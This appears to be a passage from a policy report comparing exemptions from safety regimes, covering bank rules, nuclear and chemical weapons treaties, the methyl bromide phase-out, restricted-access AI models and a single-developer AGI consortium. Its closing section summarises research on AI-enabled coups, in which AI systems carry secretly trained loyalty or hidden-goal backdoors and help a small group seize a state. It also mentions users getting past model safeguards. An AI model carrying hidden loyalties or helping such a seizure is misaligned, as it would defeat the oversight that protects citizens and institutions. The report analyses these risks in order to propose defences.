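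Those who suffered most had no say in the exemption and usually did not know about it. Other banks paid part of the cost of SVB's failure, families in Oak Ridge lived beside a contaminated creek, and the passengers on the jet could not have known how the Army checked its transponders. The exempt organisations worked to get or keep their exemptions. SVB lobbied for the higher threshold, the Department of Energy fought the environmental groups in court, and the Pentagon withdrew its support from the ROTOR Act just before the vote. This is roughly what Olson's theory of small, well-organised groups predicts.

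The exemptions removed different safeguards. SVB's mainly removed a financial cushion and some early tests, but supervisors could still enter the bank and read its accounts. The weapons plants had no independent inspector for decades. The Army could stop broadcasting a signal from its helicopters, but controllers still saw them by other means. The evidence that an exemption did harm is strongest for the weapons plants, where environmental enforcement changed markedly after judges and legislators ended the exemption. The evidence is moderate for SVB and very weak for the collision, considering only the missing broadcast.

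A wider exemption may have mattered more in the collision near Washington. Federal rules required the airline to have a formal system for managing safety, and the airline shared data with other airlines and the FAA. The Army was subject to the Pentagon's safety rules instead, and the board found that it did not fully comply with them. This comparison has limits, because the airline and the FAA both had formal safety systems and neither prevented the collision.

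How fast the damage appears also affects whether anyone corrects an exemption. SVB failed publicly in two days. Within a week, members of Congress introduced a bill to restore the stricter rules, but it did not pass. Pollution from weapons plants built up over decades, and outsiders began to challenge it effectively only after they obtained documents.

Something went wrong in all three cases, so they also cannot show how often exemptions end badly. An estimate would have to include the exempt banks that survived, the Navy's reactors and the many sensitive flights that landed safely. Safe results are hard to interpret too, because an exempt organisation may have been careful or lucky, and the exemption often removes the records that would show which.

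## What happened when treaties exempted the strongest states?

States with enough bargaining power can get exemptions from treaties as well as from domestic law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to its other members. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to all its members, but the United States passed a law limiting inspections on its territory. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, rich countries had to apply every year to keep using a banned pesticide, and this exemption had almost disappeared within about a decade.

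### Two classes of nuclear state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. No other country can join them by testing a bomb later, and their grandfathered status has no end date.

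| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Having nuclear weapons | May keep them and build more | Must not make or acquire them |
| Passing them on | Must not give them to anyone or help other states make them | Must not receive them or seek help in making them |
| Inspections | No duty to accept any | Must accept them on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith, but have no weapons to give up |

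The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), bans non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear weapons in Article II. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Each state must make a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the state's records against their own measurements, seals and cameras. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly enough for one bomb.

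The five nuclear-weapon states have instead voluntarily offered some of their facilities for inspection, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. Each state can leave out its weapons plants and withdraw material from the sites it lists. As a result, inspectors in the United States can only check what is at the chosen sites, whereas inspectors in Japan can investigate whether any of the country's plutonium is missing. The United States first made its offer in 1967 because West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The offer only partly addressed this concern, because the IAEA spends little of its limited budget on inspecting states that may legally have nuclear weapons.

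The other members gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline or limit on warheads. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, later sued Britain and other nuclear-armed states for failing to do so. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight on whether a legal dispute with Britain had existed when the case began, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case.

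The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia made most of these cuts as the Cold War ended, through agreements with each other or on their own initiative, so Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably contributed only a little. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

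The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. This gave the non-nuclear members more leverage than they have now, because they could threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five recognized nuclear states did not disarm. They gave up that threat in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely in return for commitments that included a stronger review process and a ban on nuclear tests.

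The conferences that review the treaty have not agreed on a final document since 2010. Accounts of the latest failure, in May 2026, differ. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differing views on disarmament. Both disagreements were real. According to Geo News, negotiators had removed from the draft a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

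The failure to adopt a final document is weak evidence that most members have lost faith in the NPT, because a single state can block the document. *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (Việt Nam News, 2026) reports that many delegations still called the treaty a "cornerstone" of international security. The separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone is a better sign of discontent. At the UN, 122 states voted to adopt it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

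### India's objection and the 2008 waiver

India took part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s but refused to sign it. It wanted states with nuclear weapons to accept obligations that balanced those of states without them, a principle the UN General Assembly had endorsed in 1965. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After India tested again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

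India's objection was consistent, but India also had a military reason to want the bomb. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. Even if the treaty had committed China to disarm eventually, the threat would have remained for years. A fairer treaty alone would therefore probably not have stopped India.

Countries that export nuclear technology responded to India's 1974 nuclear test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992, its members agreed to supply reactors and fuel to countries other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards. India refused, so it could buy very little. In September 2008, after three years of American diplomacy, the group's 45 governments unanimously waived this condition for India. In return, India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear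 tests and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards, but not the other eight or its weapons plants.

Supporters of the waiver pointed out that it brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than decades of refusing to trade. Critics replied that India got most of the treaty's commercial benefits without accepting its main duty, and that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. SIPRI estimates that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in January 2025. But Pakistan, which got no waiver, went from about 60 to about 170 over the same period. India's larger arsenal is therefore poor evidence that the waiver led it to build more warheads, although Pakistan may have built some of its own in response to the waiver.

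Other governments soon used the waiver to support their own claims. Pakistan asked the United States for a similar deal, without success. China agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors and argued that an agreement it made before joining the suppliers' group in 2004 covered the sale. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and one reason it gives is that the waiver favoured India. India applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. China opposed admitting India while India remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

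Pakistan and China might have acted much the same without the waiver. Pakistan was already trying to match India's arsenal, and China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s. No member has left the treaty in the hope of getting a deal like India's. The waiver gave India's rivals an argument and made it harder for the United States to object to China's sales, but there is little evidence that it led any other country to seek nuclear weapons.

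### Why the nuclear treaty has lasted

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them now. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, the five states it recognises as nuclear powers had them, and Israel probably did too. Since then only India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built any, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Almost every country is now a member, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

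This record is evidence against a simple form of the unravelling argument, in which one exemption leads everyone else to stop complying. A country without nuclear weapons often has more to fear from its neighbours than from a distant great power, so it can benefit from an unequal treaty that restrains its neighbours. The treaty also exempted the states least willing to comply. In 1968 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have signed a treaty that required it to disarm, so the realistic alternative was probably no treaty.

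The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may deserve less credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than the record suggests. The weapons are expensive and difficult to make. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which reduced their need for bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. Governments that never wanted the bomb also lost little by joining, so members might have been less likely to seek it even without the treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result depends on how well they measured each government's desire for the bomb before it joined.

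Some of these influences depended on the exemption, since the United States could not have offered Japan nuclear protection without nuclear weapons. But the exemption also gave the five exempt states more control over other states. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five have vetoes, so they help enforce a ban from which they are exempt. Some proposals for an exclusive international AI project would divide states in a similar way.

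### American limits on chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons. Members declare certain chemical plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects some of them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or undeclared. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it (Tucker, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2001).

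Some American conservatives opposed the Convention. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that it would probably be unenforceable without a stricter policy towards violators, and that American forces should be able to destroy an enemy's chemical weapons and the plants that make them. The United States ratified the Convention in 1997, but the law Congress passed to carry it out, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, placed three main limits on inspections.

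Section 307 lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he determines may threaten national security. Section 304 bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory abroad, so other members must trust an analysis done in the United States, which is a problem if they suspect the American government. Both provisions remain in force in Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

Section 402 reduces the number of plants that have to report or accept routine inspections. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses. The American law exempts any mixture that contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. In 2000 the Convention's members settled on a threshold of about 30% for Schedule 3. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of a mixture containing 70% of a Schedule 3 chemical handles 700 tonnes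 of that chemical, which it might have to declare in another country but not in the United States.

The Act also requires a warrant if the owner of a site refuses to let inspectors in. For a challenge inspection, the government has to show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The warrant requirement is less clearly an exemption, because the Convention allows for members' constitutional rules on searches. The president must report to Congress each year on inspections, including any abroad that another country disrupted or delayed, but the Act does not list inspections that the president refused among the report's required contents.

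The limits were meant to protect military and commercial secrets. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the Convention's inspections, which already had safeguards for secrets. According to Tucker, the Clinton administration accepted the limits in a deal with Senate leaders to get the Convention ratified. The Convention's supporters hoped to revise the limits when the House and Senate reconciled their versions of the bill. They never had the chance, because Congress put the Senate's bill unchanged into a large spending act (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

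### Did other countries copy the United States?

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* noted critics' early warning that the American provisions might give other nations an excuse to adopt similar positions. The best evidence that this happened comes from India, whose Parliament passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* two years after the American law.

The American law forbids sending samples "to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". The Indian law, in the copy from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, forbids analysis "in any laboratory situated outside the territory of India". The Indian government may also refuse an inspection on grounds of national security or economic interest, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 4 in The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000). The economic ground goes further than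 the American law, but the Indian power covers only chemical weapons production facilities. An American president can refuse inspection of any facility.

India probably borrowed the rule on samples from the United States, given the similar wording and the timing. India might have wanted such a rule anyway, but the American example at least made it easier to defend. Tucker wrote in 2001 that Russia had also taken steps to duplicate the American exemptions, but he gave no details. The evidence therefore suggests that one important country, and perhaps a second, copied the United States, out of the 143 members at the time.

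Late compliance by the United States had a clearer effect. American officials did not declare the country's chemical industry sites until May 2000, three years after the deadline, partly because Congress was slow to pass the implementing law. Until then, OPCW inspectors could not visit American companies, so European companies received a large share of the inspections. Tucker reports that in 1999 European governments refused further inspections until the United States complied. Iran used the American delay to excuse its own late declaration. The European governments behaved like the conditional developers in the unravelling example, except that they used their refusal to press the United States to comply.

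Several governments weakened inspections in other ways. Some restricted inspectors' access to plants and records, and members approved rules that let host officials copy everything in inspectors' notebooks and computers. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a member must try every form of consultation before it requests a challenge inspection, although the Convention makes consultation optional. According to Tucker, American officials also interpreted inspectors' access narrowly. Many governments wanted to protect their secrets, so it is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the American law.

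Tucker feared that such problems could fatally undermine the Convention, but members still carried out its central task. They had destroyed all declared stockpiles by July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its own. But no member had requested a challenge inspection when Tucker wrote, and apparently none has since, so presidents have had no occasion to use section 307. The power may still have discouraged the United States from requesting inspections elsewhere, since the other country could have claimed the same right to refuse. The United States also had other reasons for caution, including protecting its intelligence sources.

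### A yearly exemption for a pesticide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi in soil and stored food. It also releases bromine, which destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the members jointly accepted as critical. American law had set a 2001 deadline, but Congress moved it to 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

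The members also agreed on the criteria for a critical use. A government had to show that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no technically and economically feasible substitute that was acceptable for health and the environment. It could get permission for new production only if users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions and existing stocks were insufficient. It also had to show that research on substitutes was under way.

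In the United States, farmers' groups and food companies sent evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the government used it to prepare a national application. An international committee of specialists, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, reviewed each application and could recommend a smaller amount. The members of the Protocol then decided at a meeting, normally by consensus, though their rules allowed a two-thirds vote. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2* gives the committee the job of reviewing applications and the members the job of assessing which uses are critical. A draft handbook from the Ozone Secretariat made the applicant responsible for providing enough information. An exemption normally covered one year, and a government that wanted to renew it had to persuade the other members again.

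The members later added conditions. For 2006, governments had to require methods that reduce emissions wherever feasible, such as covering fumigated soil with nearly airtight plastic film, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By 2007, applicants were supporting their requests with national strategies for managing methyl bromide, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9* records.

The members approved tonnages for specific uses. The first American list for 2005, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*, totals about 8,942 tonnes. Tomatoes and strawberries in open fields accounted for more than half of this, and smokehouse ham for less than one tonne. The members added more uses before the year began.

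The approved amounts fell steeply over the next decade:

| Year | All industrialised countries (tonnes, approximate) | United States (tonnes, approximate) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,000 | 9,600 | 60% |
| 2006 | 13,400 | 8,100 | 60% |
| 2007 | 9,200 | 6,700 | 74% |
| 2008 | 7,000 | 5,400 | 77% |
| 2009 | 5,300 | 4,300 | 81% |
| 2010 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,600 | 2,100 | 80% |
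| 2012 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 79% |
| 2014 | 480 | 440 | 92% |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 | 87% |

The United States requested no 2017 critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide. Its share had risen for most of the period because other countries gave up the chemical faster.

### The dispute over the American share

Pesticide Action Network complained in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that the American exemption for methyl bromide in 2005 was 37% of the country's 1991 consumption. The Protocol had limited industrialised countries to 30% in the two previous years. American use could therefore rise in the year the ban took effect.

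European governments had objected to this before the ban began. At a special meeting in March 2004, the members reached a compromise that limited new American production for 2005 to 30% of the 1991 level and required users to take the rest from stocks. American companies held roughly 13,000 tonnes at the start of 2005, more than the whole exemption for that year. Environmental groups thought users should exhaust these stocks before anyone produced more. The American government wanted to keep a reserve, and *Other Regulatory Information* still described the shrinking inventory as a "safety net" in 2008.

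The Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the government's rule for 2005 in court. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the members' decisions on critical uses were not law that American judges could enforce. Other countries could still press the United States at the next meeting, and the committee continued to reduce American requests. For 2008, the United States asked for about 6,400 tonnes and received about 5,400. The procedure gave other countries regular opportunities to reduce a powerful country's exemption, although it did not prevent that country from getting a large one.

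### Did the procedure or the substitutes end it?

Substitutes clearly mattered. Flour mills turned to heat and other gases, and many growers combined older fumigants with less permeable film. Without these alternatives, the members would probably have kept approving methyl bromide for crops worth billions of dollars. The approved tonnage may therefore have fallen simply because farmers were switching for their own reasons and needed fewer exemptions.

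Comparing Europe with the United States suggests that policy mattered too. The European Union's exemptions fell from about 4,400 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009, while the American exemption fell by about 55%. Spain and Italy also grew large amounts of strawberries and tomatoes, so crops alone don't explain the difference. But soils and pests vary, and California restricted some of the alternative fumigants. Since the international procedure was the same for both, the European decline is better evidence that determined governments can reduce exemptions than that the procedure can.

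Another exemption for methyl bromide provides a more useful comparison. EPA (2006), the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on critical uses, notes that American law also exempts quarantine and preshipment uses, which kill pests in traded goods. The Protocol does not cap these uses or put them to a yearly vote. Worldwide consumption for them stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, while consumption for critical uses fell almost to zero. This is partly because many importing countries require fumigation with methyl bromide and trade has grown, so substitution may have been harder than on farms. Still, the European Union stopped quarantine use in 2010, which suggests that at least some users could have switched sooner.

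The procedure probably also encouraged the development of substitutes. Applicants had to show research on alternatives, and the prospect of a smaller exemption the next year gave companies a market for them. Nobody knows how much of the decline would have happened anyway. Substitutes probably made the decline possible, and yearly review, together with pressure from other countries, probably sped it up.

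### What makes an exemption shrink

| | Nuclear-weapon states | US limits on chemical inspections | Critical uses of methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the exemption? | The treaty itself, since 1970 | The United States | The other members together with the applicant |
| Who has to argue for a change? | Those who want to end the exemption | Those who want to end the exemption | The government that wants to renew it |
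| What happens if nobody acts? | It continues | It continues | It ends |
| Who can block its removal? | Any of the five | Congress or the president | No single country, if the members vote |

The most important difference is probably that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption continues when the parties fail to agree, while an exemption under the Montreal Protocol ends. All five nuclear-weapon states must approve any amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so each can preserve the exemption by refusing. When members of the Montreal Protocol rejected a request for methyl bromide, the ban remained. The Montreal rule addresses Tullock's worry about entrenchment better than a promise to negotiate does, because the government that benefits has to win a new decision each time.

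An end date is less useful if the exemption and the ban expire together. Non-nuclear states could have refused to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, but that would also have released their neighbours from the ban on making bombs, so their threat to let it lapse was not very credible. An AI treaty that exempted the leading states for ten years would give the other members more leverage if the exemption expired but the treaty's obligations continued.

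An exemption is easier to narrow when it covers a use instead of a country. Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States had to justify methyl bromide for tomatoes separately from methyl bromide for ham, so it could lose one exemption when a substitute appeared and keep the other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require Britain to show which military task requires each of its nuclear warheads. The Montreal Protocol exemptions also specified precise tonnages, so other governments could see whether an exemption was shrinking. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides no comparable measure of progress towards disarmament.

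Even special treatment for a whole class of countries can end if it has a deadline and those countries get help to meet it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2015 to stop ordinary uses of methyl bromide, and a fund financed by richer countries paid for much of the phase-out. Most developing countries met the deadline, though a few then applied for small critical-use exemptions of their own. The extra time went to countries that were poorer and less responsible for damaging the ozone layer, so the other members had reason to accept it as fair.

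Yearly review takes a great deal of governments' and experts' time, and an industry with good lawyers can prepare a better application than a small one. States will also resist it for anything they think their survival depends on. The United States could accept a vote on exemptions for its strawberry growers, but neither it nor Russia would have let other countries vote each year on whether it could keep its nuclear weapons. Article VI could have set interim targets or required more reporting, but no wording could have given the five nuclear-weapon states a substitute for those weapons that they trusted.

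## Should a chosen few have AI capabilities that others are denied?

Most exemptions free someone from a duty, such as undergoing an audit. Some instead give the holder a capability denied to others, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does by allowing five states to have nuclear weapons. AI developers now do this on a modest scale by giving vetted users models with fewer safeguards. Some researchers want to go much further and let a single international body build AI that nobody else may build. Both approaches aim to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, but they leave everyone else dependent on those who have the capabilities.

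### Models for approved users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not release the model to the public because it feared that doing so would make large cyberattacks more likely (Nolan, 2026). Instead, it offered the model to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company later invited another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, among them water, power and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

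Anthropic has since sold the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can buy Fable, which blocks or limits risky work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. For the original Glasswing partners, Anthropic's classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) monitored requests but did not block them, according to *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of the company's safety report. An approved user has something like a waiver, granted by a company instead of an official.

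The waiver makes little difference to most work. By late November 2026, both products had reached version 5.2, and Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 74.6% for Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, the company published a 5.2 score only for Mythos, so outsiders cannot tell from the table how much the safeguards limit Fable, the public version, in those fields.

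OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026 with its GPT-6 Astra model. It planned a broad release but let only a limited group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

| Restricted access | Who qualifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements | Anthropic, working with the US government |
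| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security teams that apply | Anthropic |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life scientists who apply | Anthropic, which set up its access for life scientists with the US government |
| Strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A small group of testers | OpenAI |

SecurityWeek describes the government's part in widening Glasswing, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes its part in the life sciences programme. Anthropic publishes test scores, prices and a safety report for each model, and discloses that it normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. But its page on Mythos 5.2 does not list the approved organisations, give the number of refusals or mention any way to appeal. A security firm that Anthropic turned down would find it hard to show unfair treatment.

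### The government's veto

The US government can overrule a developer's choice of users. On 12 June 2026, after reports that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which Fable users were American, so it shut off both models worldwide. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported that two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

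*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and Dragos, two American companies that were early users, kept the preview version while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has since argued that Washington should not have withheld the model from Australia, Britain and its other close intelligence partners (HeadTopics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*).

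The episode is real evidence that organisations can lose a restricted capability overnight through a decision they have no say in. The government had a security reason for its order, and the interruption was short. But a European hospital that relied on such a model could not vote for the American president or Anthropic's directors.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's main argument for restricted access is that software makers need to find flaws in their products before attackers do (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026)). Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a product, and its maker fixes a tenth of the remaining ones every week. After 12 weeks about 280 are left, so an attacker who gets an equally good model then has far fewer flaws to exploit than on the first day.

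The benefit shrinks if customers are slow to install the fixes. It also doesn't extend to products whose makers were left out of the programme. Such a product still has all 1,000 flaws and becomes a more attractive target. Anthropic has partly addressed this. In August 2026 it built Mythos 5 into a security product and announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

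Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that every partner was using the model at large scale within weeks, and Mondaq mentions reports that it found flaws people had missed for decades. This is fairly good evidence that the model helps defenders find flaws. It is much less clear whether the head start has prevented attacks, because nobody seems to have compared the partners with similar organisations outside the programme.

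The head start may also be short. Anthropic reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Opus 5.5, a later model that Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards, scored 67.6% when tested without those safeguards. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers can use it too.

Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur, argues in The Wire that the safeguards hinder the wrong people. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company defended itself with an open model. Kaushal writes that a classifier cannot reliably tell defenders from attackers, so it sends much legitimate security work to a weaker model. Attackers, he says, "face no classifier at all". That claim is too strong, because an attacker who uses Fable meets the same safeguards as everyone else. But attackers can switch to an open model, and a small firm without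 approval may have no model as good as Mythos to defend itself with.

Kaushal also points out that exempting small companies from compliance costs does little for a start-up in Bengaluru, which needs access to the best models at a price it can pay. He objects that a company that sets the safety standard also benefits from it, which would be true even if the standard were good. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith.

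### One permitted developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most extreme form of exclusive access. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Under their plan, governments would ban everyone except one international consortium from training models above a computing limit. Cloud companies would enforce the limit on their customers. Member states would track AI chips and refuse to export them to countries that had not joined or did not comply. The consortium would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would move to stronger models only if it succeeded.

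Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting AI training outside the consortium to 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone could download in 2024, took about 38 times as many operations to train. The limit would have to fall as methods improved, so the consortium's monopoly would cover more and more kinds of AI.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, say the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. The original proposal would provide less oversight than that, because it combines broad participation in the ban with narrow participation in the most advanced research. The consortium would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Countries could join for the economic benefits and greater safety without seeing that research. Most members would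 therefore have to obey the ban without being able to check what the exempt consortium was doing.

To keep control of the consortium, the other states would need inspectors with access to its models, code and records, and with the skill and computing power to understand them. They would also need a way to stop a training run without the consortium's help, for example by holding some of the digital keys that its chips required. And they would need to be sure that no country could seize the site and continue alone. Inspection would conflict with secrecy, since every additional inspector could leak a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, but a small country could not stop a great power from taking the site by force.

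Voting rules would also matter. Suppose the consortium has 20 members and needs 14 votes to begin each training run. Any seven members can block a run by voting against it. If training instead continues unless 14 members vote to stop it, any seven members can keep it going even if the other 13 want to stop.

Even a formal veto may not last. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against another country without Britain's consent, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress had never heard of it when Congress passed a law in 1946 that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with foreign countries. Britain responded by building its own bomb. A member of the AI consortium might be unable to respond by building its own advanced AI, because it would have given up large-scale training.

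Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large organisation can keep secrets, but Soviet spies inside the project passed bomb designs to Moscow. The researchers also do not discuss whether governments would agree to their proposed consortium, and no international laboratory has ever had a monopoly on a technology that states considered vital to their security. Their claims about how the consortium would behave are therefore mostly hypothetical.

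Later treaty proposals handle research above the limit differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let developers train large models under strict oversight, including audits of their models, security and governance. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk became unacceptable. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty that would halt dangerous AI development for everyone but let people keep using existing AI. Under conditional permission, several developers could check one another, but any of them could make a disastrous mistake. A general halt would prevent a monopoly, but it would also stop much of the safety research on advanced models that the consortium was supposed to do.

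### How AI could help someone seize power

A monopoly on advanced AI could also threaten the country that has it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group could use such AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they stress that the AI of early 2025 was far less capable.

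| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People who seize or hold power need many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse | Historical evidence |
| AI could replace soldiers and officials, and obey one leader | Scenario that requires much more capable AI |
| One developer may get far ahead of the rest | Evidence of rising training costs, plus forecasts |
| A few people in that developer or in government may get sole use of its best systems | Inference from how companies and governments work now |
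| They could then take over military systems, secretly build weapons or weaken courts and elections | Scenario |

Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have computing power of about 10^23 operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run a workforce of between one million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person, though this estimate is very rough.

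The systems could hide their loyalty to their leader. An executive could have AI systems secretly train the next generation to be loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on, eventually to a system the military buys. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such deception is still basic and easy to discover.

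Someone plotting a coup might need only a small force if other troops did not intervene. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These cases are weak evidence about countries like the United States, because coups have been rare in mature democracies.

Exemptions could make sole access easier to get and to hide. A chief executive could demand a model without safeguards or monitoring by arguing that they slow work or create legal risk, and a president could cite national security. If no law covers internal use, outsiders may not know that the model exists. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that developers had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. SB 53 has since made large developers report to California on catastrophic risks from internal use, but its definition of catastrophic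 risk covers mass casualties and major damage and does not extend to an executive's political ambitions. The EU AI Act excludes military systems, which might matter most in a coup.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a secret loyalty. Armed forces should buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers should log how their staff use models and keep even senior executives from getting around the safeguards. The researchers would also share different abilities with different groups:

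| Ability | Who should have it |
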